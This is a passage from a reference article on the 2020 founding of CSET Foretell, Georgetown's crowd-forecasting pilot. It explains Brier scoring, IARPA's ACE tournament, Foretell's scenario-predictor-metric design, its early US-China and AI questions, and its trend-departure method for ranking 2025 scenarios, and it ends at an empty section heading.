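# The founding of CSET Foretell, Georgetown's crowd-forecasting site, in 2020

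## Why a security think tank built a forecasting site (2011 to early 2020)

Foretell was a website where volunteers put probabilities on outcomes in technology and security policy, such as how much the United States and China would trade in the coming year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened it as a pilot in June 2020. The center hoped the forecasts would help policymakers judge which of several possible futures was becoming more likely. The US intelligence community had already sponsored a four-year contest to test the method, and two of CSET's senior people had worked at the agency that ran the contest.

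### How a crowd makes a forecast

Crowd forecasting combines many people's probability estimates into one forecast, on questions with checkable answers. For example, if four people put the chance that an export rule will take effect by December at 50, 60, 80 and 90 percent, the simplest combined forecast is the plain average, 70 percent. In December, the organisers settle the question by checking a source they named in advance, which is called resolution.

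They then score the forecasts, often with the Brier score, which began as a way to grade weather forecasters. The version that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used takes the gap between forecast and reality for each possible outcome, squares it and adds up the squares. If the export rule does take effect, the crowd's 70 percent earns

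(0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and always forecasting 50 percent earns 0.5. If the rule takes effect, the four people score 0.50, 0.32, 0.08 and 0.02, an average of 0.23. The crowd's 0.18 is better than that average but worse than the best member's score. If the rule doesn't take effect, the crowd scores 0.98 and its members average 1.03. The crowd's advantage is 0.05 in both cases, because with this scoring method the averaged forecast always beats the members' average score by twice the variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore helps more when members disagree more, but a crowd that leans the wrong way still scores badly.

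The Brier score also encourages honesty, since someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely does best on average by reporting 70 percent. Confident mistakes bring large penalties, such as 1.62 for a 90 percent forecast of something that never happens.

### The ACE tournament

In June 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, invited research teams to find better ways of combining people's forecasts than a simple average. Its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), said that many events relevant to national security leave too little data for a statistical forecast and so require human judgment. Earlier research had found that individual experts, and groups of experts who discussed their answers, did worse than a mathematical average of many independent judgments. IARPA wanted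 to know whether teams could improve on that average by giving more weight to some forecasters.

The plan covered four years, a base year and three optional ones that a team got only if it performed. IARPA would give all the teams the same questions, about 100 a year, on political, military, economic and technological events. Each team's combined forecast had to beat the unweighted average of a separate control group's forecasts by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and more than that in the fourth. IARPA planned to use the last year to try the teams' software with intelligence community analysts. It also planned to test whether readers understood the output, requiring an average comprehension score of 85 percent in the second year and 95 percent in the third.

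Five teams began forecasting in 2011, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won. Tetlock had spent about two decades collecting predictions on world affairs from 284 experts, whose forecasts were often little better than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation. Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* (2016) states the funder's understanding that those results alarmed intelligence officials and led IARPA to create ACE.

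The project recruited through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, who were 83 percent men and had an average age of 36. Forecasters competed on leaderboards. Those who answered enough questions received $150 that year regardless of their accuracy, because IARPA had ruled out paying for accuracy.

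What makes the results informative is that Mellers and colleagues ran experiments inside the tournament. They randomly assigned people to train or not, and to work alone, in teams or in a prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year the researchers put 60 of the best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. The average Brier scores for the second year, leaving out the markets, depended on when in a question's life people made the forecast:

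| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. But superforecasters were not randomly assigned to their elite teams, so their lead reflects both their talent and any benefit from those teams. Teamwork helped ordinary forecasters more than training did, and in a question's first week trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones.

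The remaining step was arithmetic. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50 percent. Tetlock, in *How much better can we get*, a set of slides, shows the formula, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a number *a*. Leaving out an error term, it comes to

log(P / (1 − P)) = a × log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the original forecast and P the adjusted one. With *a* at 2, the 70 percent from the earlier example becomes about 84 percent. The reasoning is that people who arrive at 70 percent from different evidence have, between them, a stronger case than any one of them has alone, so *a* goes up with the diversity of the group. The adjustment cuts the score from 0.18 to about 0.05 if the event happens, and raises it from 0.98 to 1.43 if it doesn't.

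Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) reported in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the project's best algorithms beat the simple average of the control group by 60 percent and the other teams by 40 percent. The algorithms were on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. The researchers credited recruitment, training and more engaging working conditions with roughly 10 percent each, and statistical methods with a further 35 percent over plain averaging. A US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, puts the margin over the benchmark at about 70 percent. Tetlock's later account gives 60 percent for the first year and 78 percent for the second. By any of these figures, the project passed IARPA's 50 percent target early.

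A more famous claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent, has weaker support. When Open Philanthropy repeated the number in 2016, it cited a news article that had qualified it with "reportedly".

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) find it puzzling that the intelligence community made negligible use of crowd forecasts in its reporting, even though the ACE tournament had succeeded and the community had its own prediction market. According to the government case study, part of the reason is that analysts seldom train to think in numbers and may not want to produce forecasts that others can score.

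Crowd forecasting had also been applied to technology before. A follow-on program at IARPA supported SciCast, a public tournament with hundreds of questions about science and technology. So by 2020, CSET could adopt a basic method that already existed.

### CSET and its people

Georgetown announced the center on 28 February 2019, the same day as Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). Its funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which had recommended $55 million over five years that January. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), CSET would assess technological developments around the world, with a focus on countries of interest to US policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs.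 Artificial intelligence was first on its agenda. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and wanted them to get better advice.

Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice on AI, which was so poorly understood, and that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to early regulation that did harm. The case for the grant depended heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

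Matheny had been director of IARPA, and his connection with forecasting went back further than that: he was the agency's named contact in the 2010 call for ACE. As director he also spoke at the IARPA's *HFC Proposers Day*|

 meeting, where the agency presented a later forecasting program to possible bidders. Dewey Murdick, CSET's first director of data science, had been a program manager and office co-director at IARPA.

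Given that background, Matheny was probably interested in a forecasting site, but this doesn't establish that the site was his idea. None of the three goals in the grant mentions forecasting. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), the main account of Foretell's purpose, thanks Tetlock and others for input, but Matheny is neither an author nor among those thanked. His omission proves little either way, since a director may well approve a project without appearing in its acknowledgments.

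Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, had given Tetlock $500,000 in 2016, partly in the hope that people would one day judge policy claims against the best available forecasts. *Future Indices* also thanks Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant. The idea could have spread through these ties, but they don't show that Open Philanthropy asked for a forecasting site.

Michael Page, who ran Foretell, was a lawyer from outside the intelligence world. His user profile on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the platform that succeeded Foretell, gives his role as "Foretell project lead". His CSET biography lists a law degree from Cornell, a clerkship with the federal appeals judge Guido Calabresi, and work as a litigator at Williams & Connolly and the Public Citizen Litigation Group. He then moved into artificial intelligence as a policy and ethics advisor at OpenAI, and came to CSET as a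 research fellow.

### Precise questions and big ones

Page and his co-authors explained their reasons in October 2020, four months after the site opened. Experts disagreed about the next five years, with some predicting an ascendant China, some the collapse of the Chinese Communist Party, and some a cold war between China and the United States. Page and his co-authors considered such predictions indispensable but hard to use, because readers could not easily tell what evidence would support or contradict them.

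Tetlock had complained about this for years. He and his colleagues pointed out in 2014 that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent. A pundit whose prediction fails can also always reply that it nearly came true or that it still will. One of Tetlock's examples was the 2015 fight over the nuclear deal with Iran. Supporters predicted that the deal would underscore American leadership, and it's hard to imagine what observation could have shown whether they were right.

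Forecasting tournaments remove this vagueness by requiring each question to have a date, a source and a rule for resolution, but a question that meets those requirements may no longer interest a policymaker. A crowd can forecast how many visas of a certain type Chinese citizens will receive next year, for example, but an official wants to know whether relations with China are getting worse. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic acknowledged this problem in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (*Science*, 2017), writing that the precision that makes a question scorable "precludes asking 'big' questions".

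Tetlock's remedy was to ask small questions in groups. In a 2015 master class (Edge, 2015), he said that tournament questions had to be "micro" and proposed clustering them to address the "macro" ones. He developed the idea in an August 2017 paper for IARPA, which Page and colleagues quote. Each short-term question in a cluster could be resolved on its own, and the answers could "collectively tip the scales of plausibility in high-stakes debates".

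In an example from his slides, the big question is whether AI is driving a fourth industrial revolution. The smaller questions are whether the program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, whether driverless Uber cars would run in Las Vegas in 2017, whether the robotics industry would pass $155 billion in 2020, and whether machines would take over half of accounting jobs by that year.

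Simple probability shows how such a cluster could work. Suppose an analyst considers two futures equally likely, and some event is twice as likely in the first as in the second. If the event happens, the odds become 2 to 1 in favor of the first. Four independent events of that kind would make the odds 16 to 1. Real events share causes, so the true shift would be smaller. An event that is equally likely in both futures wouldn't change the odds, however well the crowd forecasts it.

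That makes the choice of questions the weak point. AlphaGo won its match, but half of accounting jobs did not vanish by 2020, and someone has to decide how much each result should count. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a later paper that builds on Tetlock's proposal, says that short-run forecasts help only if the events are precursors of the long-run outcome. Accuracy scores can't test that, because a crowd could earn excellent Brier scores on a cluster of questions that have no bearing on the debate they were meant to inform.

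Tetlock had in mind a series of tournaments to find good clusters. Page and colleagues describe Foretell as a simplified version, in which CSET's staff picked the measurable quantities themselves and looked at how far the crowd expected each to depart from its past trend.

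## The site opens: design, first questions and recruitment (May to September 2020)

CSET began recruiting forecasters before it formally introduced the site. The May issue of the *Forecasting Newsletter* (2020), published on programmer Nuño Sempere's website, included the center's call for unpaid volunteers whose predictions would inform policy. Sempere signed up, and by November he led Foretell's leaderboard.

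At least two questions opened before CSET announced the site on 8 June in *Introducing Foretell* (2020). *How many postings for U.S. jobs requiring machine learning skills will be* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020) opened on 29 May, and a question on trade with China opened the next day. Later in the week of the announcement, Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, described the futures that the first questions were meant to tell apart. The site dated their post 12 June at 2:09 a.m. UTC, which was the evening of 11 June in Washington, and Page and colleagues later cited it as 11 June. INFER (2022), the program that took over from Foretell that year, put the founding in "early 2020", which probably includes the months of preparation.

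CSET thought the pandemic made it the right time to launch Foretell. COVID-19 could reverse or speed up existing trends in US-China relations, globalization and the adoption of technology, and experts were making striking predictions that sometimes conflicted. The introductory post quoted five of these predictions. Orville Schell saw the beginnings of a cold war with China, while Minxin Pei expected the pandemic to expose how brittle Xi Jinping's rule was. Naomi Klein imagined homes that would also serve as schools, doctors' offices, gyms and, if the state decided, jails. David Cyranoski thought video calls might strengthen international science, and Steven Metz expected public health to matter as much to security as foreign adversaries did.

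But the pandemic also made the evidence harder to interpret. If trade or visa numbers fell in 2020, the cause might be closed borders and a weak economy rather than greater hostility between the two governments.

### From a cold war to a trade figure

CSET used three terms to describe how it turned a prediction like Schell's into something a crowd could forecast. A scenario describes how part of the world might look in three to seven years. A predictor is a near-term trend, stated in plain language, that would signal movement toward the scenario. Every forecast question on Foretell was a metric, meaning a measurable quantity or event, usually three to 18 months ahead, that stands in for the predictor.

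In CSET's example, the scenario is a new cold war and the predictor is rising tension between the United States and China. One metric for that tension is the total of US-China imports and exports by 31 December 2020. Another is the likelihood of military conflict in the South China Sea by 30 September. CSET wanted several metrics for each predictor because no single metric would capture it fully.

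Breaking a prediction down like this helps people see where they disagree. One person might accept that a cold war is coming but doubt that trade would fall, since hostile countries can still trade a lot with each other. Another might expect trade to fall because of the virus.

The trade question shows how much information a forecast question could lose. *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2020) gave forecasters five ranges, and the middle one ran from $450 billion to $600 billion. Trade in 2019 had been about $560 billion, so it could drop by almost a fifth and stay in the same range. Foretell's question about 2021 used narrower steps of $80 billion. CSET also acknowledged in its background note that the pandemic had cut trade further, on top of a trade war that began in 2018. A low total by itself would therefore have been weak evidence of a cold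 war.

### Three versions of 2025

Aiken, who was CSET's survey specialist, and Page built their scenarios from two uncertainties, US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry. Each could go up or down, which gives four combinations:

| | Tensions rise | Tensions fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry does well | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated |
| AI industry does badly | Domestic & Securitized | Left out |

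In Domestic & Securitized, the economy deteriorates through 2021 and doesn't recover. The United States and China clash in the South China Sea and almost completely separate their economies. Large technology companies survive, but private money for AI startups and basic research dries up. Defense funding grows, and researchers publish less openly, partly because defense grants restrict publication.

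Virtually Integrated is the optimistic scenario. The economy rebounds, and both governments put trade and stability ahead of their disputes. Technology companies keep hiring remote workers around the world even after migration recovers. The pandemic has made people familiar with automation, so demand grows for health screening, driverless cars and factory robots, and investors put large sums into the industry.

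Tense Economic-Security Balance combines that technology boom with worsening relations and rising defense budgets. Industry wants foreign talent and free trade, which conflicts with efforts to protect research and supply chains, and this becomes the defining issue in US politics. Technology companies resist restrictions on hiring and trade more boldly.

Page and colleagues argued in October that each future called for different policies. A remote AI workforce, for example, would change what immigration rules could achieve. Officials could choose policies that worked tolerably in all three futures, but these would work less well than policies designed for the one that occurred.

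The reason for leaving out the fourth combination changed. In June, Aiken and Page wrote that its most likely cause was an "AI winter", a slump in the field that would make AI less important to security anyway. In October, Page and colleagues wrote instead that they had consulted experts and judged the combination unlikely. Without it, none of the three scenarios would fit if tensions and AI investment both fell.

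Each scenario had seven or eight predictors. Tensions with China had by far the most metrics, with questions on trade, bans on particular companies, the trade truce of January 2020, visas, territorial conflicts and public opinion. Three predictors had none, and Aiken and Page's tables had "Seeking suggestions" beside them:

- increasing public interest in automation
- growing contention over the openness of research
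- growing contention over skilled migration and international supply chains

A metric on contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies was still "forthcoming". CSET apparently kept editing the tables after June, since two of the three questions they list on Chinese O visas seem to date from September. The gaps therefore probably remained after the launch. All three gaps affected Tense Economic-Security Balance, the scenario that depended most on political conflict inside the United States, and made that scenario the hardest to detect.

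### What the first questions asked

Here are six of the early questions, slightly shortened. The ranges for Pentagon grants come from a repeat of that question for the second half of 2021.

| Question | Answer ranges | Source for resolution |
|---|---|---|
| What will US trade in goods with China total in 2020? | Under $300 billion; $300–450 billion; $450–600 billion; $600–750 billion; over $750 billion | US Census Bureau |
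| How many US job postings from July to September 2020 will require machine-learning skills? | Under 20,000; 20,000–35,000; 35,000–50,000; 50,000–65,000; over 65,000 | Burning Glass Technologies |
| How many new H-1B applications from the "Big 5" technology companies will the US grant from October 2020 to September 2021? | Under 5,000; 5,000–7,500; 7,500–10,000; 10,000–12,500; over 12,500 | US Citizenship and Immigration Services |
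| How much will the Pentagon spend on AI grants from June to December 2020? | Under $30 million; $30–70 million; $70–110 million; $110–150 million; over $150 million | Dimensions grant database |
| How many times will Japan's air force respond to Chinese military aircraft from April 2020 to March 2021? | Under 675; 675–750; 750–825; 825–900; over 900 | Japanese government |
| If Biden wins, what percentage of O visas will go to Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2021? | Under 2; 2–3.5; 3.5–5; 5–6.5; over 6.5 | US State Department |

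Other questions had yes-or-no answers and shorter deadlines. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's records include questions on whether India would keep its ban on TikTok through 14 July, whether Germany, France, Italy or Spain would announce new restrictions on Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of July, and whether China or the United States would withdraw from the trade truce by the end of August. Another was whether Chinese forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September. A later version counted only weapons fired with lethal intent, so a Chinese ship ramming a Philippine one would not count.

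The questions were precise, but some were only loosely connected to their predictors. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many times will the Japanese Air Force respond to threats* (2020) counted toward US-China tensions. CSET's background note pointed out that Japan is a US treaty ally, but the flights mostly reflect China-Japan relations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many new H-1B visa applications submitted by the "Big 5" tech* (2020) was used to represent skilled migration in general. It covered five companies, while about 108,000 people a year enter the United States on H-1B skilled-worker visas.

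The metric for open research was odder. It divided the number of AI publications by the number of job postings for researchers with machine-learning skills (Page and Heston 2020, *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*). A burst of hiring would lower that ratio even if all the new researchers published freely, because papers take time to write.

### The question that depended on the election

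On 28 September CSET opened a pair of questions about O visas, which go to people with "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science, business and sports, and to their assistants and families. Forecasters estimated the share of these visas that would go to Chinese nationals in the coming fiscal year, once assuming Joe Biden would win the presidential election and once assuming Donald Trump would. Under the rules in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of O visas will go to Chinese nationals* (2020), the site would score only the question whose assumption matched the election result.

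CSET asked for the percentage of O visas that went to Chinese nationals, to separate the effects of politics from those of the pandemic. The total number of O visas had fallen by about half in a year, from 31,831 to 16,034, but the number for Chinese nationals had fallen by about 60 percent, from 1,758 to 688. Their share had dropped from 5.5 to 4.3 percent, which suggested that the pandemic was not the only cause. The trade question did not adjust for the pandemic in this way.

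By late October the crowd expected a share of about 4.5 percent under Biden and 3.5 percent under Trump. *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States* (Page 2020) used the 2019 total to convert the gap of about one point into more than 300 people "at the top of their respective fields". That number is too high, because the total includes assistants, spouses and children. The gap was also small compared with the crowd's uncertainty. The forecasts gave a 68 percent chance of a share between 2.9 and 6.0 percent under Biden, and between 2.1 and 5.0 percent under Trump.

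Page hoped that conditional questions could help policymakers compare choices, such as whether to adopt a proposed regulation. Policymakers would want to know how the outcomes would differ, but only one of the two possibilities happens, so nobody can check whether the crowd was right about the difference.

### How the site worked

CSET chose the metrics and gathered past data for them. Cultivate Labs, a company that runs forecasting platforms, created and maintained the site and worked with CSET to recruit forecasters and keep them involved. It stayed with the platform under both later owners. The second, RAND, credits Cultivate Labs with building and operating the platform.

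The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the clearest account of the forecasting rules, but it describes the successor site, so details may have differed in 2020. A forecaster enters a probability from 0 to 100 percent and writes a short rationale. The crowd forecast starts as the plain average of everyone's forecasts, and the organizers may later give more weight to people with good records. Forecasters can update as often as they like, but only their last forecast of the day counts. The site's staff make the final decision on the correct answer.

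Scoring used the Brier score, which also works when a question has several ranges. Suppose someone puts 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 percent on the five trade ranges, and the middle one turns out to be right. The basic formula gives

0.05² + 0.20² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.335

If the top range is right instead, the score is 1.235. A raw score depends heavily on how hard the question was, so someone who answered only easy questions would look highly skilled. The leaderboards therefore used a relative Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the crowd. A forecaster who scored 0.335 on a question where the crowd scored 0.400 would get a relative score of about −0.065, and lower is better. The archive lists relative scores for questions from the summer of 2020.

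Besides forecasting, outsiders could suggest metrics through the site, propose whole scenarios by email, and ask for clarification when a question was unclear. CSET hoped to keep collecting better metrics for every predictor this way.

### Scenarios from Hwang and Clark

In late July the site published scenarios by two other writers: Tim Hwang, a research fellow at CSET, and Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI.

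*The Impact of COVID-19 on the ML Research Field* (Hwang, 2020) considered what a weak economy might do to machine-learning research. In an AI winter, companies would hire fewer people and researchers would publish less. In an AI spring, demand for contact tracing, medical research and "virus-proof" automation would keep money coming in. Metrics such as the numbers of publications and job postings could point to either outcome, depending on whether they fell or rose. A third possibility was that total output would hold steady while priorities shifted, for example away from fairness or from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. This shift would have been the hardest to detect with the questions available, because two of its three metrics were still pending.

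In *COVID-19 Surveillance Strengthens Authoritarian Governments*, Clark (2020) described a longer chain of events. Governments buy AI surveillance systems to fight the virus, and companies that have lost other business rush to build them. In democracies, public opposition leads to legal limits. Authoritarian governments, especially China's, continue the surveillance and collect more data, which makes their systems better and cheaper. These governments then export the technology to developing countries, partly in exchange for more data. By 2025, even democracies feel pressure to adopt it.

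That story depends on what happens in China and in the countries that buy from it, but the available metrics were mostly about the United States. Of Clark's five predictors, the two most central to his argument were China's growing share of surveillance markets, talent and research, and governments' expanding use of the technology. Neither had a working metric, only pending ones and requests for suggestions.

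One question on the site was about US government grants for surveillance-related AI. A grant counted if its abstract mentioned AI or machine learning along with a term such as "surveillance" or "facial recognition". Because of the pandemic, the grants counted in 2020 could easily include research on tracking disease.

By the end of August, CSET had published five scenario posts. One of them, by Maia Nikoladze, took Klein's warning from the introductory post and turned it into metrics.

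### Who the crowd was

By October, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, whom Page and colleagues described as primarily graduate students in relevant fields. The following month Vanessa Pineda, director of professional services at Cultivate Labs, reported in *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (2020) that more than 500 people had received accuracy scores, on 20 questions.

Far fewer people answered any one question. The trade question attracted 48 forecasters, the one on machine-learning jobs 68, the H-1B question 78, the Biden half of the O-visa pair 80 and the Japanese air force question 86. Many never returned to update their answers. The 48 trade forecasters made 63 forecasts in total, so at least 33 forecast only once. Two of the top performers Pineda interviewed updated about once a week.

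A fall cohort of volunteer "forecaster ambassadors" also joined the project, including Molly Hickman, a master's student in computer science at Virginia Tech. She was new to forecasting with probabilities but was already one of the site's best performers. Pineda also interviewed a former academic with a doctorate in political science, a doctoral candidate in public administration at a university in China, and Sempere, who met two teammates every week to debate questions. None of the top forecasters was an expert on the subjects of the questions.

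The group was a crowd in the sense that many people made forecasts and the site combined them, but it was neither a sample of the public nor a panel of specialists. Graduate students in related fields probably read much of the same news and scholarship, so they might share mistakes that averaging can't remove, such as overestimating how quickly relations with China would worsen.

Having few forecasters makes this worse. Suppose 48 people give a range an average probability of 10 percent, and then ten classmates join and each give it 50 percent. The plain average rises to about 17 percent, even if all ten got the idea from the same seminar.

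The Good Judgment Project's volunteers weren't specialists either, and they did very well. But that project was larger and paid its active forecasters, while Foretell relied on people interested enough to forecast without pay. Page and colleagues planned to compare the crowd's accuracy with subject-matter experts' during the rest of the pilot. The comparison could show whether the students were good forecasters, but it might miss mistaken assumptions they shared with the experts.

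## From forecasts to scenarios: the October 2020 method

By the fall of 2020, Foretell's crowd had forecast trade, visas, job postings and Pentagon grants, but these forecasts alone didn't show which of the three 2025 scenarios was becoming more likely. *Future Indices*, which CSET released on 19 October according to a preview in Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), proposed a way to tell. Page and colleagues compared each forecast with the metric's own past and treated large departures as signs of where the world was heading.

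Peter Scoblic and Tetlock had made a similar proposal in *Foreign Affairs* the week before. They wanted planners to write scenarios first and then use groups of forecast questions to get early signs of which scenario was coming true, as Axios reported in *A new science of prediction* (2020).

### Measuring surprise

The method has five steps. The first two, which CSET had been using since June, were to break a scenario into predictors and find metrics for each predictor. Third, CSET collected each metric's past values, showed them to the crowd and asked for a forecast. Fourth, it compared that forecast with a historical projection, the value the metric would reach if its past pattern continued. The gap between the two is the trend departure. Fifth, CSET put the trend departures on a common scale and averaged them.

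The projections came from exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight than old ones. In the simplest form, which MathWorld's *Exponential Smoothing* describes, the forecast is an estimate of the metric's current level, updated whenever a new value arrives:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

With α at 0.5, the latest value counts for half, the one before it for a quarter and the one before that for an eighth. If a metric had stood at 100 for years and then dropped to 80, the new level would be 90. CSET used a fuller version called AAA, which also tracks a trend and a seasonal pattern. Excel offers this version as a standard function, according to Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS function*. The calculation uses only the metric's past values, so a new tariff or a virus affects the forecast only after it has changed those values.

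A gap of $100 billion would be startling in a steady metric and ordinary in an erratic one. CSET therefore divided the gap by the width of the projection's 95 percent confidence interval, the range that should contain the value 95 percent of the time if the past pattern holds:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − historical projection) / width of the 95 percent confidence interval

A score of 1 means that the crowd's forecast differs from the projection by the full width of that range. If the width is measured from bottom to top and the projection is in the middle, a forecast with a score beyond 0.5 falls outside the range. CSET reversed the sign where necessary so that a positive score always meant movement in the direction the metric named, such as "decreasing U.S.-China trade".

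### The trade example

Page and colleagues illustrated the measure with US-China trade, first for a year that was already over and then for a forecast.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | $560 billion (actual) | $505 billion (crowd forecast) |
| Historical projection | $669 billion | $647 billion |
| Gap | $109 billion | $142 billion |
| Width of confidence interval | $71 billion | $156 billion |
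| Trend departure | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The 2021 gap is larger but gets the smaller score because the historical data by then included the 2019 drop in trade. Trade had followed its trend closely until 2019, which kept the interval narrow. Missing the trend by $109 billion that year made the series look much more erratic, which widened the interval. Forecasting two years ahead instead of one also widens an interval, but that seems to have mattered little here, since CSET later gave the width for 2020 as $151 billion. With the old width of $71 billion, the 2021 forecast would have scored 2.0.

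That makes sense for a measure of surprise, since a second bad year is less surprising than the first, but it's a drawback for anyone tracking a lasting change. If hostility between the two countries kept trade low for five years, the projection would fall toward the new level and the score would gradually return to 0, even though relations had not improved.

The scores also measured departure from the projected trend, not change from year to year. The crowd expected trade to rise slightly, from $491 billion in 2020 to $505 billion in 2021, but the 2021 forecast still counted as evidence of "decreasing" trade because the projection was higher. Similarly, the public opinion metric scored 0.5 toward rising tensions, although CSET reported soon afterward that the crowd expected the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China to stay at about 73 percent through 2021. That share had been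 between 40 and 47 percent from 2005 to 2018, which presumably kept the projection low.

According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive, trade in 2021 came to more than $640 billion, an outcome the crowd had given a 9 percent chance when the question closed. On this metric, extending the old trend was more accurate than the crowd's forecast.

### From metrics to a ranking

To score a predictor, Page and colleagues averaged its metrics. The table gives their results and the direction each scenario expects.

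| Predictor | Metrics | Average | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising US-China tensions | Less trade 0.9; fewer Chinese O visas 1.1; unfavorable views of China 0.5; Chinese flights near Japan 0 | 0.6 | Yes | Opposite | Yes |
| Rising Pentagon investment in AI research | Contracts 0.4; grants 0 | 0.2 | Yes | Opposite | Yes |
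| Rising commercial investment in AI research | Big-tech revenue 0.3; private tech fundraising 0.3; machine-learning job postings 0 | 0.2 | Opposite | Yes | Yes |
| Rising skilled migration | Big-tech H-1B visas −0.3 | −0.3 | Opposite | Yes | Not a predictor |
| Growing remote tech economy | Remote software jobs 5.2 | 5.2 | Opposite | Yes | Not a predictor |

For tensions, the plain average is (0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.6. The brief also shows what happens if an analyst considers trade especially important and the flights near Japan unimportant. With weights of 50 percent for trade, 10 percent for the flights and 20 percent for each of the others, the score becomes

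0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77

which rounds to 0.8.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions, Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance, were the most likely, and almost equally so. The crowd expected both tensions and Pentagon investment to run above trend, which made Virtually Integrated less likely. Commercial investment slightly favored Tense Economic-Security Balance over Domestic & Securitized. CSET planned more questions about globalization and friction between the Pentagon and the technology industry to help determine which of the two was more likely.

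Some of the scores behind this conclusion are very small. When CSET later sorted metrics into categories, it treated scores under 0.3 as no departure from trend, though it admitted the boundaries were arbitrary. By that standard, neither kind of investment had departed from its trend, and the evidence against Virtually Integrated was mostly about tensions.

### What happens if the scores are added up

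Page and colleagues did not calculate a score for each scenario. The following calculation is this reference's own and doesn't appear in *Future Indices*. It adds the predictor scores for each scenario, reverses the sign where the scenario expects the opposite, and divides by the number of predictors:

- Virtually Integrated: (−0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 5.2) / 5 = 0.86
- Tense Economic-Security Balance: (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.33
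- Domestic & Securitized: (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 − 5.2) / 5 = −0.86

Including remote work moves the scenario that the brief ranked last to first place and one of its two favorites to last. Without it, Tense Economic-Security Balance stays at 0.33, Domestic & Securitized gets about 0.2 and Virtually Integrated about −0.2, which matches the published ranking. Page and colleagues listed the 5.2 for remote work in their table but left it out of their discussion of which scenarios were likely.

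A remote-work score well below 5.2 would still change the ranking. Virtually Integrated overtakes Domestic & Securitized once the score passes 0.9, and takes first place once it passes about 2.6. CSET later calculated that the crowd's forecast of remote work for an earlier period, July to September 2020, had a trend departure of 1.7. With that score, Tense Economic-Security Balance would lead, but Virtually Integrated would still rank above Domestic & Securitized.

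Page and colleagues wrote in the brief that they could "in principle" score whole scenarios, but they stopped at predictors because, until they had more metrics and predictors, scoring scenarios would magnify errors in selection and weighting without adding enough insight to make up for it. The calculation above supports them, since a single metric decides the result. But their own ranking has the same problem. They must have weighed the predictors against each other somehow to call two scenarios most likely, and without a formula readers can't see how much remote work counted. They also called the finding preliminary and advised readers to combine it with conventional analysis.

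There is a good argument for giving remote work less weight, although the brief doesn't make it. As with Tetlock's question clusters, an event is strong evidence for one future over another only if it is much more likely in that future, however surprising it is. Suppose the pandemic sends programmers home in both futures, so that a boom in remote work has a 90 percent chance in Virtually Integrated and a 60 percent chance in Domestic & Securitized. The boom then multiplies the odds in favor of Virtually Integrated by only 1.5, whether its trend departure is 2 or 5. That ratio can't be worked out from trend departure, so CSET's analysts would have to estimate it separately for each predictor.

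### Choosing the metrics

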